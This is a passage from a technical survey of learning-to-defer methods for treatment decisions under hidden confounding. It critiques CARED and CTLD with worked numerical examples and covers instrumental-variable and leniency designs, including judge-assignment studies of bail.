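The optimistic version replaces the lower bounds with the upper ones. A flexible policy with unlimited data defers wherever this average is lower than the costs of both actions. The formula includes the expert's mean outcome, which the interval rule leaves out.

At Λ = 1 the policy never defers. The upper and lower bounds coincide, and each CAPO estimate is the recorded mean under that treatment. If the recorded means differ by D in favour of treatment, treating costs −D, not treating costs D, and deferring costs (1 − 2e(x)) · D. Because e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, the cost of deferring falls between the other two. For the informed expert's charts, the three costs are −0.8, 0.8 and 0. This matches the earlier result that an analyst who assumes unconfoundedness will never see a reason to ask the expert.

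At Λ = 4, the average costs are as follows.

| Expert | Treat | Don't treat | Defer, conservative | Defer, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | −0.125 | 1.25 | **−0.45** | 0.11 |
| Coin-flip | 0.06 | 1.06 | **−0.28** | 0.28 |

The conservative version defers to both experts, which is right for the informed expert but wrong for the coin-flip expert. In the optimistic version, treating has the lowest cost in both rows, so it treats in both cases, which is right for the coin-flip expert but wrong for the informed one. Ghoummaid and Shalit advise choosing between the versions according to the use case. In this example, the right choice depends on whether the expert beats the best fixed treatment, which is what the hospital wanted to learn.

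Changing Λ does not solve the problem. The optimistic version treats everyone in both hospitals at every Λ. The conservative version starts deferring to the coin-flip expert at Λ = 1.8 and to the informed expert only at about 3.1. In the hospital with one ward for each expert, patients under the conservative version average 1.0 if Λ is below 1.8, 0.875 if Λ is between 1.8 and 3.1, and 0.975 if Λ is higher. As with ConfHAI, reaching the best possible average of 1.1 would require a separate Λ for each ward.

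The costs also overstate the value of consulting an expert. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a fee by adding it to the cost of deferring. With the conservative costs at Λ = 4, CARED would keep deferring to the informed expert until the fee reached 0.325 per patient, although consulting her gains only 0.2 over treating everyone. For the coin-flip expert, the limit is 0.34, so at a fee of 0.33 CARED would defer to him but not to the informed expert.

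### Costs measured against different standards

Wide ranges explain only part of these errors. Suppose a large randomized trial had measured both CAPOs exactly, at 1.0 with the drug and 0.5 without it. The ranges would shrink to points, and the two versions of CARED would be the same. In the informed expert's hospital, treating would have a cost of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and deferring would have a cost of (0.5 + 1.0)/2 − 1.2 = −0.45. CARED would therefore treat everyone and lose 0.2 per patient, even though both CAPOs are known exactly.

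This happens because the costs compare the options with different alternatives. The cost of treating compares the drug with no drug, which is worth 0.5. The cost of deferring compares the expert with the opposite of whatever she did, which CARED values at 0.75 on average. Treating looks better partly because its alternative is worse. If treatment has the higher CAPO and both CAPOs are known, CARED defers only when

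E[Y | X=x] > CAPO under treatment + (1 − e(x)) · CATE

When asking the expert has no cost, the correct condition has only the first term on the right. In this example, the second term raises the threshold from 1.0 to 1.25, so the expert's 1.2 no longer meets it.

At Λ = 4, uncertainty moves the bar for deferral to 0.875 in the conservative version and 1.44 in the optimistic one. The conservative version therefore makes the right decision about the informed expert because her charts leave the treatments' values uncertain, and better information would make its decision worse. If each option's cost were the negative of its mean outcome, the costs would be −1.0, −0.5 and −1.2, and the best option would have the lowest. Mozannar and Sontag's loss would work with those costs too, since its consistency doesn't depend on how the costs are chosen. Ghoummaid and Shalit call their costs one option among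 many and mention other combinations of upper and lower bounds that would express more or less risk aversion.

### Testing the guarantee

Ghoummaid and Shalit claim in their Theorem 1 that if the bounds are valid for a patient, the policy that minimizes the loss gives her an outcome at least as good as she would get from either the expert's decision or the interval rule's.

In the proof, suppose treatment is the better option for a patient. If the expert treated her, deferring has the lowest cost and she gets the better outcome. If the expert did not treat her, the lowest-cost choice is either to treat her, which improves her outcome, or to defer, which leaves it unchanged. The interval rule does no better than CARED. When the ranges do not overlap, both policies get the patient the right treatment. When they overlap, the interval rule defers, so its outcome is the same as the expert's.

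The proof uses the conservative costs, and the result does not hold for the optimistic ones. Suppose a patient's outcome range is 3 to 10 without treatment and 0 to 5 with it, and her actual outcomes are 3.5 and 4, so the expert was right to treat her. Treating costs 10, not treating costs 2, and the optimistic cost of deferring is 10 − 4 = 6, so the policy withholds the treatment. According to a comparison in the paper's appendix, the conservative version does at least as well as the optimistic one when the expert was right about a patient, and the reverse holds when the expert was wrong.

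Two conditions limit how far the theorem applies to a policy in use. One is that the bounds must be valid, meaning that the ranges contain the patient's own two potential outcomes, whereas sharp CAPO bounds are ranges for averages. In the running example, every patient scores either 0 or 2 with the drug, and the informed expert's charts give a range of 1.0 to 1.75, which contains the true average but no patient's actual outcome. Ghoummaid and Shalit cite a result that the B-Learner's bounds are valid on average, but this does not make them valid for each patient. Ranges of 0 to 2 with the drug and 0 to 1 without it would contain everyone's outcomes, but deferring would then have the lowest conservative cost on every chart, and the policy would be at least as good as the expert because it would always ask her.

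The other condition is harder to meet. The theorem selects the lowest-cost option for each chart separately, using the expert's action and the patient's outcome. A policy in use has only the covariates, so it must choose one option for everyone who shares them. In the paper's first example, deferring had the lowest cost if the expert had treated the patient, and treating had the lowest cost if she had not, but the covariates don't show which case applies to a new patient.

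Suppose that every patient with those covariates would have an outcome of 2 without treatment and 6 with it, and that the expert treats 60% of them. The ranges of 1 to 4 and 5 to 9 are then valid for every patient. Sharp bounds would be narrower, but the theorem requires only valid ones. The average conservative cost of deferring is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 3 = −1.8, which is lower than the −1 for treating. CARED therefore defers, and the average outcome is 4.4, compared with 6 under the interval rule, which treats everyone.

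A deployed CARED policy can do worse than the interval rule, and can also do worse than the expert, even when the bounds on the averages are correct and sharp. At Λ = 2, the coin-flip expert's charts give ranges that contain both true averages. The interval rule treats everyone, for a mean of 1.0, while conservative CARED defers, for a mean of 0.75. The opposite failure occurs with the informed expert and exactly known CAPOs, where CARED averages 1.0 and the expert averages 1.2.

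### The generalization bound

A separate theorem concerns the gap between the training data and future patients. It limits how far the expected loss, computed with the true bounds, can exceed the average training loss, computed with estimated bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

- a term for the complexity of the policy class
- a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n
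- a term for the error in the estimated CAPO bounds.

The theorem assumes that outcomes and the policy's raw scores are bounded. It also assumes that the complexity term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for linear and logistic functions, decision trees of limited depth, and neural networks with suitable regularization. The estimated bounds must approach the true ones at a rate of n^(−1/(2+r)), for some r between 0 and 2. With r = 1, ten times as many charts reduce the last term to a little under half its size. The B-Learner can reach such rates if its first-stage models are accurate enough.

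As with ConfHAI, the constants are large. If outcomes are at most 2 in absolute value and scores lie between −1 and 1, the sampling term at 95% confidence is about 142/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about two million charts. The theorem also bounds the surrogate loss, not the policy value. In the running example with the coin-flip expert at Λ = 4, the conservative policy would reach the lowest possible loss with unlimited data but still defer to the wrong expert.

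### Results on the synthetic benchmark

Ghoummaid and Shalit first tested CARED on the synthetic benchmark from the ConfHAI experiments, where the true log Λ is 2.5. They ran ten trials, each with 2,000 training records and 10,000 test records. They estimated the bounds with gradient-boosted trees and used a logistic policy with the conservative costs. They varied the assumed log Λ from 0.01 to 4 (Λ from about 1 to 55).

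Policy regret here measures how much a policy improved on treating no one. CARED did best at every assumed value and always improved on the expert. ConfHAI and Kallus and Zhou's method improved on the expert only in a range around the true value, and did noticeably worse than the expert at many other values. CARED also beat the interval rule and a policy that never defers, which picks the treatment with the higher lower bound when the CATE interval contains zero.

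The results at the lowest setting, a log Λ of 0.01, are puzzling because a flexible policy with unlimited data would almost never defer there. Any advantage over the expert would have to come from acting on the covariates alone, or from deferrals that a logistic policy makes because it cannot match the best boundary. The experiment reports regret but not deferral rates, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. At the highest settings, the conservative version tends to defer, which is fairly safe in a benchmark where the expert is skilled and deferring carries no penalty.

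Li and colleagues later ran CARED on the same benchmark, also with ten trials, and got a different result. CARED's performance deteriorated significantly when the assumed Λ was far from 2.5, much as ConfHAI's did. Li and colleagues had a competing method of their own, as Ghoummaid and Shalit did when they tested ConfHAI. Because the two papers' results for CARED conflict on the same design, its tolerance of a wrong Λ is not well established.

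### An expert who is perfect on 59% of cases

The second experiment added a simulated expert to Jesson and colleagues' version of the infant-health data. The expert always chose the better option if the mother had worked during pregnancy (about 59% of cases) and otherwise repeated the choice in the original records. Ghoummaid and Shalit generated 1,111 versions of the dataset and dropped the 111 in which the treatment effect varied implausibly widely between children. They trained a policy on each of the remaining 1,000 at each of several values of Λ.

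Unlike the earlier tests on these data, this one measured the mean outcome of all the children, including those the expert handled. CARED did better than the expert at every assumed value of Λ. At the values Ghoummaid and Shalit call reasonable, it also beat the other methods and came closest to a policy that always chooses the better option. At very high values, its results approached the expert's. ConfHAI did better than the expert only when the assumed value was close to the true one, and it deferred a small fraction of cases.

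The researchers also plotted the mean outcome against the share of cases deferred. CARED did better than the interval rule, ConfHAI and random deferral when each deferred the same share of cases. Its best result came at a deferral rate of about 0.6, almost exactly the share of cases in which the researchers had made the expert perfect. They take this as a sign that the policy had learned which cases the expert handled well.

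That reading is plausible, but the match in rates is indirect evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the deferred children were mostly those whose mothers had worked. Some deferrals may have made no difference, because acting leads to the same outcome as asking a perfect expert when the better treatment is already clear from the covariates.

The design also made the expert's strengths easy to find. Whether the mother worked during pregnancy is a recorded covariate, so even a logistic policy can use it to separate the children the expert always gets right from the rest. A doctor's good and bad cases may differ only in ways that aren't recorded in the chart, and a policy based only on the chart cannot then route them separately. The experiment shows that CARED can learn which cases to defer when a recorded covariate identifies those the expert always gets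 right. It does not test a choice like the one in the two wards, where the better expert's charts also overstate the treatment's benefit.

CARED cannot assign a cost to an expert whose past decisions are not in the records. Ghoummaid and Shalit leave the case of several named experts to future work, but ConfHAIPerson handles it.

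## CTLD: deferring when the outcome ranges overlap

CARED's cost of deferring depends on the outcome recorded in each patient's chart. Li and colleagues (AAAI 2026) see this as a weakness because a single outcome depends partly on chance. Their method, CTLD (causal-target-based learning to defer), instead bases deferral on how much the CAPO ranges for the two treatments overlap.

Li and colleagues give the example of a patient whose outcome range is 5 to 15 without treatment and 8 to 18 with it. The expert treats her, and her outcome could be 17 or 9 depending on unrecorded factors. CARED's conservative cost of deferring is 5 − 17 = −12 in the first case and 5 − 9 = −4 in the second, although the covariates are the same. Li and colleagues argue that this variation can make the learned policy unreliable. They also object that CARED defers whenever deferring has the lowest cost, without directly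 measuring the uncertainty about which treatment is better.

### Building the target

CTLD first estimates sharp CAPO ranges for a chosen Λ. It uses neural networks to estimate the propensity score and the outcome quantiles, then puts these estimates into the formula for the bounds without the B-Learner's correction for errors. It then converts each patient's two ranges into three probabilities, which form the "causal target".

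The probability of deferring is the length of the overlap between the ranges divided by the length of their union. In the example, the overlap runs from 8 to 15 and the union from 5 to 18, so the probability is 7/13, or about 0.54.

The probabilities of the two actions come from the midpoints of the ranges, M(0) and M(1). If U is the length of the union, the probability of treating is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 · (M(1) − M(0)) / U))

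and the probability of not treating is the remainder. Dividing by U moves both probabilities towards one half when the ranges are wide. Here the midpoints are 10 and 13, which gives 0.39 for not treating and 0.61 for treating. The full target is therefore 0.39, 0.61 and 0.54, whichever outcome the patient has.

These numbers add up to 1.54, because only the two action probabilities have to add up to one. An ordinary softmax cannot reproduce them, so CTLD uses an asymmetric softmax that *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) used to solve a problem in classification. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, an analyst can recover the expert's accuracy by dividing the probability of deferring by the probability of not deferring. For the moderator who was right 80% of the time, that is 0.44/0.56, or about 0.8. But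 if an overconfident network gives deferral a probability of 0.6, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 150%. Cao and colleagues proved that losses of this type have this problem whenever they treat deferral as just another label.

In CTLD's version, the model computes a score for each of the three options. An ordinary softmax over the two action scores gives the action probabilities, and the probability of deferring is

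exp(deferral score) ÷ [exp(deferral score) + exp(lower action score)]

This always lies between 0 and 1, and deferral has the highest probability exactly when it has the highest score.

The training loss adds a measure of how far the model's action probabilities are from the target's to a weighted measure of the same gap for deferral. For a new patient, the policy picks the option with the highest of the three probabilities. In the example, 0.61 is higher than 0.54, so CTLD treats the patient, even though Li and colleagues present her as a case of significant overlap.

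### How much overlap deferral requires

One of the two actions always has a probability of at least one half, so CTLD can defer only if the overlap covers more than half of the union of the two ranges. The exact threshold varies from 0.5, when the midpoints coincide, to about 0.6, when one range is a shifted copy of the other. The interval rule defers on any overlap. Given the same bounds, a CTLD model that matches its target therefore defers only patients whom the interval rule would also defer. However, CTLD does not ensure, as the interval rule does, that every recommended treatment is the better one on average.

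In Cao and colleagues' classification setting, the third output estimates the expert's accuracy. Comparing this with the model's highest probability makes sense because both are chances of being right. CTLD uses the overlap instead of the expert's accuracy, but the overlap is not a chance of being right, so it is unclear why a highest probability of 0.61 should outweigh an overlap of 0.54.

The comparison can go wrong when one range is much wider than the other. Suppose patients would average between 4 and 6 without a new drug and between 1 and 10 with it. The overlap is only 2/9, or 0.22, because the range for the drug is wide. The midpoints are 5 and 5.5, so the target probability of treating is 0.53. CTLD therefore gives everyone the drug, although the drug might lower their average outcome by as much as 5.

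Such ranges are typical of rarely used treatments. The width of a treatment's range is proportional to the share of patients who did not receive it. If outcomes are equally spread out under both treatments, the widths have the ratio 1 − e(x) to e(x), and the overlap can exceed half of the union only if e(x) is between one third and two thirds. If doctors give the drug to one in five patients with the same characteristics, e(x) is 0.2 and the target would not favour deferral at any Λ.

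CTLD can also defer unnecessarily. If the outcome ranges for both treatments run from 5.0 to 5.1, they overlap completely and CTLD defers, although the choice of treatment hardly matters on average and the expert's time may be expensive.

### The two experts again

At Λ = 4, CTLD treats everyone in both hospitals of the running example.

| Expert | Probability of not treating | Probability of treating | Probability of deferring | Mean outcome | Mean outcome if deferred |
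|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Coin-flip | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

This is right for the coin-flip expert, to whom conservative CARED wrongly defers, but wrong for the informed one. Changing Λ makes no difference, because even as Λ grows without limit, the overlap reaches only 7% of the union for the informed expert and 20% for the coin-flip expert. In the hospital with one ward for each, patients would average 1.0 at every Λ, slightly better than deferring in both wards (0.975) but short of the best possible 1.1.

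### Should the target include recorded outcomes?

In Li and colleagues' example, the outcome does not change CARED's decision. Treating costs 15 − 8 = 7 and not treating costs 18 − 5 = 13, so deferring has the lowest cost whether that cost is −12 or −4. The outcome only changes the weight on deferring from 25 to 17, compared with a weight of 6 on treating.

The noise also averages out over many patients, because the best solution under Mozannar and Sontag's loss depends only on expected costs. In the informed expert's charts, the weight on deferring averages 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With 100 charts, the standard error of that average is about 0.09, and the weight on treating is 0.325 below the average. If the bounds are accurate, 100 charts are usually enough for CARED to make the right choice here.

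The objection is stronger when few patients resemble one another and the policy is a large network that can fit individual outcomes. Replacing each recorded outcome with the estimated mean for patients with the same covariates and treatment would remove the noise without changing the expected cost, if the estimates are accurate. CTLD does not entirely remove the noise, because its networks estimate the ranges from the same recorded outcomes, and the ends of those ranges depend heavily on a few very good or very bad outcomes.

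A larger drawback of leaving out the outcome is that CTLD's target, like the interval rule, does not reflect how well the expert's patients do. In CARED's costs, only the recorded outcome does. If a large trial had measured both CAPOs exactly, the ranges would shrink to two separate points and the overlap would be zero. CTLD would then never defer, even to an expert who chose the right treatment for every patient.

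### What the regret theorem compares

Li and colleagues' main theorem relates the training loss to regret, the gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value. It states that

(regret of the learned policy) − (regret of the target's policy) ≤ (U_max / √2) · √(R(g) − R*)

Here R(g) is the model's expected loss, R* is the lowest possible loss, and U_max is the largest union length for any patient. As training brings R(g) down to R*, the right-hand side falls to zero.

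The theorem compares against the policy that follows CTLD's target, which need not be the best policy. The paper obscures this by using π* for both the target's policy and the policy with the highest value. In the informed expert's hospital, a model that matched the target perfectly would satisfy the theorem, with zero on both sides, and still do worse than deferring by 0.2 per patient.

The theorem also seems to need a further condition. Suppose everyone has the ranges from the new-drug example, where the target probabilities are 0.53 for treating and 0.47 for not treating. A model that learns 0.49 and 0.51 will withhold the drug. Its excess loss is about 0.003, so the theorem limits the difference in regret to about 0.34. But if patients would average 9 with the drug and 5 without it, which both ranges allow, the difference is 4. The inequality would be plausible for a policy that chose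 actions at random according to its probabilities, but CTLD always picks the most probable option, so a small error near a tie can reverse the decision for everyone.

### Tests on synthetic and infant-health data

On the synthetic benchmark from the ConfHAI experiments, Li and colleagues varied the assumed log Λ from 0.1 to 4. CTLD had lower regret than nearly all the other learned policies and performed close to an oracle policy with access to both potential outcomes. Its results were stable across the whole range, unlike those of ConfHAI and CARED.

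Coming close to the oracle is weak evidence that a policy defers well, because the benchmark's covariates nearly reveal who benefits. In Ghoummaid and Shalit's formula for the data, the treatment effect is a linear function of the covariates, with a standard deviation of about 4, plus an unrecorded yes-or-no factor that shifts it by only 1. The covariates alone could identify that factor correctly for about 96% of patients. A policy that never deferred could therefore do almost as well as the oracle. The stability may have a similar explanation. In the running example, Λ has no effect on CTLD because CTLD never defers.

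The second experiment followed Jesson and colleagues in using the infant-health data with the hidden confounder, and its results are averages over 200 versions of the dataset. CTLD again achieved a higher mean outcome than nearly all the other learned policies across the range of Λ. Its deferral rate was always less than a third of CARED's, and Li and colleagues describe this as a sign of efficiency.

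Whether so little deferral is desirable depends on the expert. In Jesson and colleagues' version, the recorded treatments come from what was originally a randomized trial. They reflect no expert skill, so a method that rarely defers has an advantage. Ghoummaid and Shalit added an expert who was perfect for 59% of the children. For those children, not deferring is harmless only if the model finds the better treatment itself. The low deferral rate may also come partly from how CTLD measures overlap. Fewer than a fifth of the children in the original data received the treatment, and CTLD's target seldom indicates deferral when treatment is that uncommon.

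Li and colleagues also varied the weight on the deferral part of the loss from 0.2 to 5, using 200 trials and fixing log Λ at 0.5. Raising the weight steadily increased the deferral rate, while the mean outcome stayed high. They conclude that CTLD learns to defer the cases that are truly uncertain. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly would make the same decisions at any weight, so the rising rate suggests that the trained model was only approximating the target. If the mean outcome hardly changed as deferrals increased, the expert did about as well as the model on the additional patients, so deferring them brought little benefit.

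## Doctors and judges assigned by chance

Every method so far needs a value for Λ, which cannot be determined from the charts. Random variation in who makes the decision sometimes offers a way around this problem. Suppose one doctor in a hospital prescribes a drug readily, another seldom does, and patients see whoever is on duty. Two patients with the same illness may then get different treatments for reasons unrelated to their health. The doctor on duty is an instrument, a source of exogenous randomness that affects the outcome only through the treatment.

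Economists call a study of this kind a leniency design. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, list applications to doctors, bail judges, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers. Write Z for the decision-maker who gets the case. A valid instrument meets three conditions:

- Random assignment: among people with the same covariates, Z is unrelated to U and to the potential outcomes.
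- Exclusion: Z affects the outcome only through the treatment. This fails if the doctor who prescribes more also gives better advice.
- Relevance: different decision-makers treat different shares of similar people.

These conditions usually give only a range for each CAPO. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe instruments as a well-known case of such partial identification. Getting a single number requires a further assumption. Monotonicity, for example, gives the average effect among people whose treatment depends on who decides. A restriction on how the hidden confounder works can give the CAPOs themselves.

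### Bounds without Λ

Suppose each patient in the running example, where outcomes lie between 0 and 2, is assigned at random to one of two new doctors. The lenient doctor treats all patients with U=1 and 80% of the others. The strict doctor treats 20% of patients with U=1 and none of the others.

| Charts | Share treated | Mean outcome | Value of treating everyone | Value of treating no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
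| Lenient doctor | 90% | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Strict doctor | 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Both | 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The first two rows use the no-assumption bounds. Of the lenient doctor's 100 patients, 50 got the drug and scored 2, and 40 got it and scored 0. These 90 patients contribute 1.0 to the average over all 100. The other ten did not get the drug and might have scored anything from 0 to 2 with it, so the value of treating everyone lies between 1.0 and 1.2.

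Because chance decides which doctor each patient sees, both doctors see the same mix of patients. Their two ranges therefore describe the same unknown number, which must lie where the ranges overlap. This puts the effect of the drug between 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so it is positive. The calculation doesn't use a value of Λ. Treating everyone also beats the hospital's current average of 0.9.

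In general, for the CAPO under treatment, the bounds are

- lower: the largest value, over decision-makers z, of E[A·Y + (1 − A)·y_min | X=x, Z=z]
- upper: the smallest value, over z, of E[A·Y + (1 − A)·y_max | X=x, Z=z]

where y_min and y_max are the worst and best possible outcomes. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove a version of this for the probability of each possible label, with any number of decision-makers, and show that every value inside the range is possible. If the decision-makers' ranges fail to overlap, at least one of the conditions must be false. The charts can never contradict a value of Λ in this way.

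As a decision-maker treats a larger share of cases, the range for treating everyone narrows and the range for treating no one widens, because each missing outcome could lie anywhere on the outcome scale. The two ranges from one doctor's charts therefore have a combined width of 2, as with the original experts. With two doctors, the analyst can take the range for treating everyone from the more lenient doctor and the range for treating no one from the stricter one, which gives a total width of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 here. If the doctors had treated 60% and 40% of their patients, the total could still be as large as 1.6, and the sign of the effect would probably remain unknown.

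### Whether to defer to the lenient doctor

The strict doctor averages 0.7, which is below even the worst case for treating everyone, so the hospital should not defer to him. The lenient doctor averages 1.1, which is within the range of 1.0 to 1.2 for treating everyone. Deferring to her differs from treating everyone only for the ten patients in a hundred whom she leaves untreated, who score 1 without the drug. In the running example, they would score 0 with it, so she is right not to treat them and deferring is better by 0.1. But if they would have scored 2 with the drug, both doctors' charts would be unchanged and treating everyone would be better by 0.1.

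A decision-maker's own charts cannot settle this kind of question without further assumptions. If both treatments share the same outcome scale, her untreated patients might have done exactly as well with the drug as without it, so the range her charts give for treating everyone always includes her own average. Only other decision-makers' charts can rule out that value, and the strict doctor treats none of the ten patients in dispute.

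The instrument still improves the decisions of the deferral methods, which only need upper and lower CAPO bounds and can take them from any source. These are the average costs that CARED would use with the bounds above:

| Doctor | Treat | Don't treat | Defer, conservative | Defer, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.30 | 0.70 | **−0.55** | **−0.35** |
| Strict | **−0.30** | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

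Both versions now make the right decision about both doctors, whereas at Λ = 4 each was wrong about one of the two original experts. This is partly luck, because CARED would still defer to the lenient doctor if her ten untreated patients needed the drug. The interval rule and CTLD treat everyone in both cases because the two ranges don't overlap.

### From a range to a single number

The usual estimate from an instrument divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in treatment rates. For the two doctors, this is (1.1 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, the true effect of the drug.

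Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that when the effect differs between people, this ratio is the average effect among the compliers, the patients whose treatment depends on which doctor is on duty. Their theorem needs monotonicity, which means here that the lenient doctor would treat every patient the strict doctor would treat. Out of 100 patients, both doctors would treat ten and neither would treat another ten, so the remaining 80 are compliers. Half of them have U=1 and gain 2 from the drug, while the other half have U=0 and lose 1, so the average effect is 0.5.

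The average effect among compliers can differ from the average effect among all patients. Suppose the strict doctor treated 60% of patients with U=1 instead of 20%. The compliers would then be 20 patients who gain 2 and 40 who lose 1, so their average effect would be zero. An analyst who applied that figure to everyone would conclude that the drug is useless, although giving it to everyone still raises the average outcome from 0.5 to 1.0.

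Chen and colleagues give a condition under which an instrument identifies a quantity for the whole population. They extend earlier work by Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), who used it to learn treatment rules from an instrument with two values. It has the name "no unmeasured common effect modifiers": the hidden factors that change how much the choice of decision-maker matters must be uncorrelated with those that predict the outcome. The CAPO under treatment is then

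Cov(A·Y, Z | X=x) ÷ Cov(A, Z | X=x)

With two doctors, this is the difference in their patients' average of A·Y, divided by the difference in treatment rates: (1.0 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.0. The corresponding formula for no treatment gives 0.5. Both values are exactly right, so the analyst could see that the lenient doctor's 1.1 is higher than the 1.0 from treating everyone, and would defer to her.

The condition holds in this example because seeing the lenient doctor raises the chance of treatment by 80 percentage points for both kinds of patient. If the strict doctor treated 60% of those with U=1, the increase would be 40 points for them and 80 for the others, and the formula would give (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.67 instead of 1.0. The analyst cannot tell the two situations apart from the charts because U is hidden. Chen and colleagues consider the condition very strong and often implausible.

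Other methods assume a particular form for the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program trained on past sales may predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs can serve as the instrument because they change ticket prices without affecting demand for travel. The algorithm searches for an outcome function whose errors average to zero for each value of the instrument. Shao proves guarantees for the resulting policy.

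This approach, known as instrumental variable regression, normally assumes that the hidden factors shift the outcome by the same amount whatever the treatment. For the two doctors, the function has to satisfy

- 0.9 × f(1) + 0.1 × f(0) = 1.1
- 0.1 × f(1) + 0.9 × f(0) = 0.7

which gives f(1) = 1.15 and f(0) = 0.65. The difference is the correct 0.5, so a policy that can only choose between the two treatments makes the right choice. But 1.15 is too high as the value of treating everyone, and compared with it the lenient doctor's 1.1 looks too low to be worth asking for. An error of this kind is unavoidable under the assumption. If U moved both potential outcomes equally, the same treatment would be best for everyone with the same covariates, and no expert could gain anything by knowing U.

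Shao also considers records from which no method can identify the effect of an action. A program may still learn from such records to imitate the expert and come close to the expert's results. This resembles deferral, except that the program doesn't consult the expert.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, use the instrument to reconstruct the hidden confounder, up to a relabelling of its values, and then adjust for it like a recorded covariate. This identifies the full distribution of each potential outcome. The method requires, roughly, that different values of the confounder produce different patterns in the data and that the instrument varies enough to separate them. These conditions are again strong, and an analyst who has never observed the confounder has little basis for judging whether they hold.

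### Bail and selective labels

The best-known use of chance assignment to compare a program with human experts concerns bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to base that decision on what the defendant would do if released. Researchers can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in hiring and in lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

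Selective labels are simpler than treatment records in that one of the two potential outcomes is known for everybody. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. Only the outcome after release can be missing, and the records of a single lenient judge are enough to bound it closely. Suppose a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of those 90 commit a crime. If she had released all 100, the number would have been between 18 and 28.

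Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to predict defendants' behaviour and asked whether judges could do better by following it. In one simulation, a rule based on the predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may have aims beyond the outcome the program predicts, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial inequity. The researchers report that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the rule could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

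One technique in this research is called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit a crime. A stricter judge, with a similar random selection of defendants, releases 80 of 100, and 14 of them commit a crime. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and hypothetically jail the ten that the program rates as riskiest. If seven of those ten did commit a crime, that leaves 11 crimes among the 80 people still released, compared with 14 among the stricter judge's 80. Every number in this comparison is on record. The comparison also doesn't require monotonicity, because it doesn't assume that the judges agree about who is dangerous.

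Contraction can only test how well a program chooses additional people to jail. The program starts with the lenient judge's ten detentions, so the result reflects the judge's choices as well as the program's. A rule that reduces crime without changing the jailing rate has to release some people whom judges jailed, and the records contain no outcomes for them. Chance assignment helps estimate outcomes for those whom a more lenient judge would have released, but not for those whom every judge would jail. Contraction alone is therefore not enough to support the headline figures.

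*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some defendants have practically no chance of release under any judge, for example because the law makes them ineligible for bail. Chen and colleagues describe filling in a bad outcome wherever experts consistently refuse as one response from this line of work. This means trusting the experts on the cases they agree about. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods of filling in such outcomes depend on unverifiable assumptions.

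The missing outcomes also matter for evaluating judges. Comparing release rates for Black and white defendants is misleading if the two groups differ in their risk of misconduct, and that risk is unknown for anyone in jail. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate each group's average risk, including the people who stayed in jail. They attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions.

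### Learning a policy from several decision-makers

Two papers from 2021 brought instruments into policy learning. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen used the assumption that gives single numbers, while Pu and Zhang worked with ranges. According to Chen and colleagues, both papers cover a choice between two treatments with a two-valued instrument, such as assignment to a lenient or a strict doctor, and Pu and Zhang's outcomes also take only two values. Chen and colleagues allow many decision-makers and learn to predict labels, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan.

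Their method handles both kinds of identification in the same way. It first estimates, for each applicant, either the probability of repayment or a lower bound l and an upper bound u on it. In the second case, it computes

w = max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0)

The sign of w becomes the training label, and its size becomes the penalty for misclassifying the applicant. If the probability of repayment is between 0.4 and 0.9, then w = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The applicant is labeled as someone who will repay, and the penalty for an error is moderately high. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels and penalties approximately minimizes its worst-case excess error.

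Chen and colleagues' method never defers to an expert. An applicant whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.9 might be more likely to default than to repay, so a rule like Jesson and colleagues' would pass the case to a loan officer. Chen and colleagues' rule decides the case by whether the midpoint of the range is above one half.

The researchers tested the method on 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They randomly assigned the applications to ten simulated loan officers, who differed in how much weight they gave to a recorded risk score. The officers also used a hidden factor, which the researchers built from the variation in repayment that a prediction model did not explain. The researchers then deleted the outcome of every loan the officers refused and trained several kinds of classifier on the rest. They repeated the experiment 50 times.

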